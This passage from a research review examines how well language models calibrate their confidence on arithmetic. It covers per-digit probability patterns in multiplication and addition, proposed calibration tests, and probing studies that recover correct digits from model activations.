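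*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that models' activations contain a well-calibrated signal of how likely an answer is to be right, but that the direction of this signal is almost at right angles to the one that controls stated confidence, so changing one hardly affects the other. The paper's method reads the calibrated signal and uses it to adjust stated confidence, which became much better calibrated.

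Larger models are still not always well calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and correctly states its chance of being right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88 per cent in the option they chose. They were overconfident on logical reasoning but underconfident on one type of question, where they stated 80.5 per cent confidence and were right 92 per cent of the time.

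### Confidence after written working

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that stated confidence followed accuracy more closely in reasoning models. Written working also makes models much better at multiplication. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models did very poorly on multiplication and division without extended reasoning. Models with it did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

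However, the working changes what a digit's probability means. Once a model has written 233,856 at the end of its working, it only has to copy the number into its answer, so it can give every digit a probability close to 1 even if the working contains a mistake. To measure the model's uncertainty about the product, a researcher would have to run the problem from the start many times and count how often the model reached each answer.

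When a model attempts an unsolved problem, it may have no answer to copy, and there may be nobody who can check its answer quickly. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving. The model estimated its chance for each one and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it resolved than to those it didn't.

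Part of that overconfidence may come from how the problems were chosen. If a model's estimates are too high for some problems and too low for others, a list of its highest estimates will contain a disproportionate share of the overestimates. The model would then look overconfident on that list even if its errors cancelled out over all problems.

### Are models less sure of the middle digits?

If a model knows the first and last digits of a product but not the middle ones, it should put most of its probability on one digit at each end and spread it over several digits at each middle position. No published study seems to have measured this directly.

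Some studies come close to answering this question. Gambardella and colleagues measured confidence in the first and last digits of products, but they didn't measure it for the middle digits or use the model's own probabilities. Singh and Strouse studied sums of long numbers in GPT-3.5, which writes three digits per token. When the answer was longer than both operands, the model always got the first three digits right but got the fourth wrong in more than 91 per cent of cases. The size of the error in that digit varied widely, though being off by one was slightly more common.

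That variation doesn't show that the model was unsure. It could have given a probability of 0.99 to a different wrong digit in each sum. Singh and Strouse did look at GPT-3.5's log probabilities, but they used them as further evidence that its errors follow a pattern.

There are some indirect reasons to expect the right pattern. Training with log loss favours it, and on multiplication and division the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its answers were off by only 9.4 percentage points on average. For addition problems, Wen and colleagues found that the vectors for wrong digits tend to lie near the boundary between two neighbouring digits, where both should have similar logits, so the model would be unsure between two digits rather than all ten. But none of this shows how a model divides its probability among the possible digits at each position in a product.

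A direct test would be fairly simple on a model with one-digit tokens and public weights. It could use 3,000 random products of two three-digit numbers, as many as *Close enough?* used for this size. A researcher would give the model the correct digits up to each position and record the probability of every possible next digit. The earlier digits need to be correct because a model that has already made a mistake may be right to give a high probability to a digit that differs from the true answer. A sample of 3,000 products would be enough to measure an accuracy of about 10 per cent to within roughly one percentage point.

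The researcher would then make a separate reliability table for each position, because combining them could hide miscalibration. Suppose the model gives its preferred digit a probability of 60 per cent at two positions, and is right 90 per cent of the time at the first and 30 per cent at the second. Across both positions, it is right 60 per cent of the time, so it looks calibrated even though it is underconfident at the first and overconfident at the second.

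Qwen3.5-2B usually gets the parity of the tens digit right even when it gets the digit wrong. If a model knows only that a middle digit is odd, it should give a probability of 0.2 to each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, rather than 0.1 to all ten digits. Its probabilities should therefore be compared with its own accuracy at that position. *Close enough?* recorded only the most probable answer to each multiplication, so its results don't show whether Qwen3.5-2B spread its probability this way.

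The same test could check whether a model is consistent. A researcher could give the model each product in both orders, such as 348 × 672 and 672 × 348, and measure the average difference in the probability it assigns to the right answer.

The form of a question can affect a model's answer. In Naganna and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiplication was more than 20 points higher when the problems were written in Python code than when they were written in symbols. To be well calibrated on both forms, the model would have to be much less confident in its answers to the symbolic problems, even though the calculations were the same.

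### Can a probe find an answer that the model doesn't give?

Low probabilities might underestimate what a model knows. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes that could often recover the right digit when the model was about to write a wrong one.

The researchers studied a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions. It writes one digit per token and gets more than 98 per cent of three-digit additions right. In nearly 320,000 sums with totals below 1,000, it gave 3,329 wrong answers. All but one had the wrong hundreds digit, 66 per cent had the wrong tens digit and 16 per cent had the wrong units digit. They therefore concentrated on the hundreds digit, which the model writes first.

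The researchers chose 800 sums so that the model got about half of them right, and used 560 to train the probes and 240 to test them. They trained one probe to read the digit the model was about to write and another to read the correct digit, both at the equals sign, just before the model began its answer. In the last layers, both probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Other probes predicted whether the model's digit would be right with up to about 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

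The model may have worked out the correct digit and failed to use it. The main objection to this interpretation is that the researchers trained the probe on correct answers, so the probe may have learned to do part of the addition itself.

Sun and colleagues tested a strong version of this objection. They trained probes to read the operands from layer 5 of the model's 26 layers, and the probes got each digit right 88 to 100 per cent of the time. If a probe could add the operands itself, it should have found the correct sum at that layer too. But probes for the sum became accurate only in much later layers, so they seem to depend on computation in the layers between.

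This is good evidence that the probes don't do the whole addition, but it doesn't rule out that they do the last step. By the later layers, the model might have the column sum and a rough estimate of the carry, and a probe could learn to combine them better than the model does. The researchers think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and they don't claim that the model contains a clean copy of the right answer.

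The choice of sums suggests another explanation, though this is an inference from the paper's figures and the researchers did not test it. The model normally gets about one sum in a hundred wrong, but it got half of the chosen sums wrong, so the ratio of wrong answers to right ones was about 95 times its normal value. Suppose that in some borderline sums the model gives 3 a slightly higher probability than 4, and 3 is normally right 80 per cent of the time. Among the chosen sums, 3 would be right in only about 4 per cent of these cases. A probe could get nearly all of them right by picking 4 whenever 3 was only slightly more probable. On ordinary sums, the same probe would be wrong in 80 per cent of these cases. It would have detected the model's uncertainty without finding a correct answer that the model had failed to use.

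The share of errors also affects how useful a probe is as a warning. Suppose a probe is 95 per cent accurate on both right and wrong answers. In 10,000 ordinary sums, the model would make about 104 errors, and the probe would flag 99 of them. But it would also flag about 495 right answers, so only one warning in six would be correct.

Some other results suggest that probes read something real. Probes trained on bare sums also detected errors in word problems with about 85 per cent accuracy when the model wrote each step as an equation. A probe that had only learned a quirk of the bare sums would probably not transfer so well, though the best accuracy was 72 per cent when the model could write its steps freely. Wen and colleagues also corrected some of a model's wrong digits by checking them against the column sum and carry potential read by probes.

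The model itself could rarely use this information. Sun and colleagues used a probe to check 685 steps in word problems, and it correctly flagged 178 errors. They then told the model that the step looked wrong and asked for another attempt. With the best wording, the model corrected only 11.8 per cent of these errors. We might expect a model that had the right answer available to do better on a second attempt, but its first answer was still in the prompt and may have led it to repeat the mistake.

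A better test would change the model's activations without using the right answer. Štefánik and colleagues corrected many errors by moving activations towards a vector for the right answer, but they had to know that answer first. *Close enough?* proposes trying to make the waves in the activations cleaner without specifying which number they should represent. If that made a model more accurate on ordinary sums, the missing information must have come from the model, because nobody would have supplied it.
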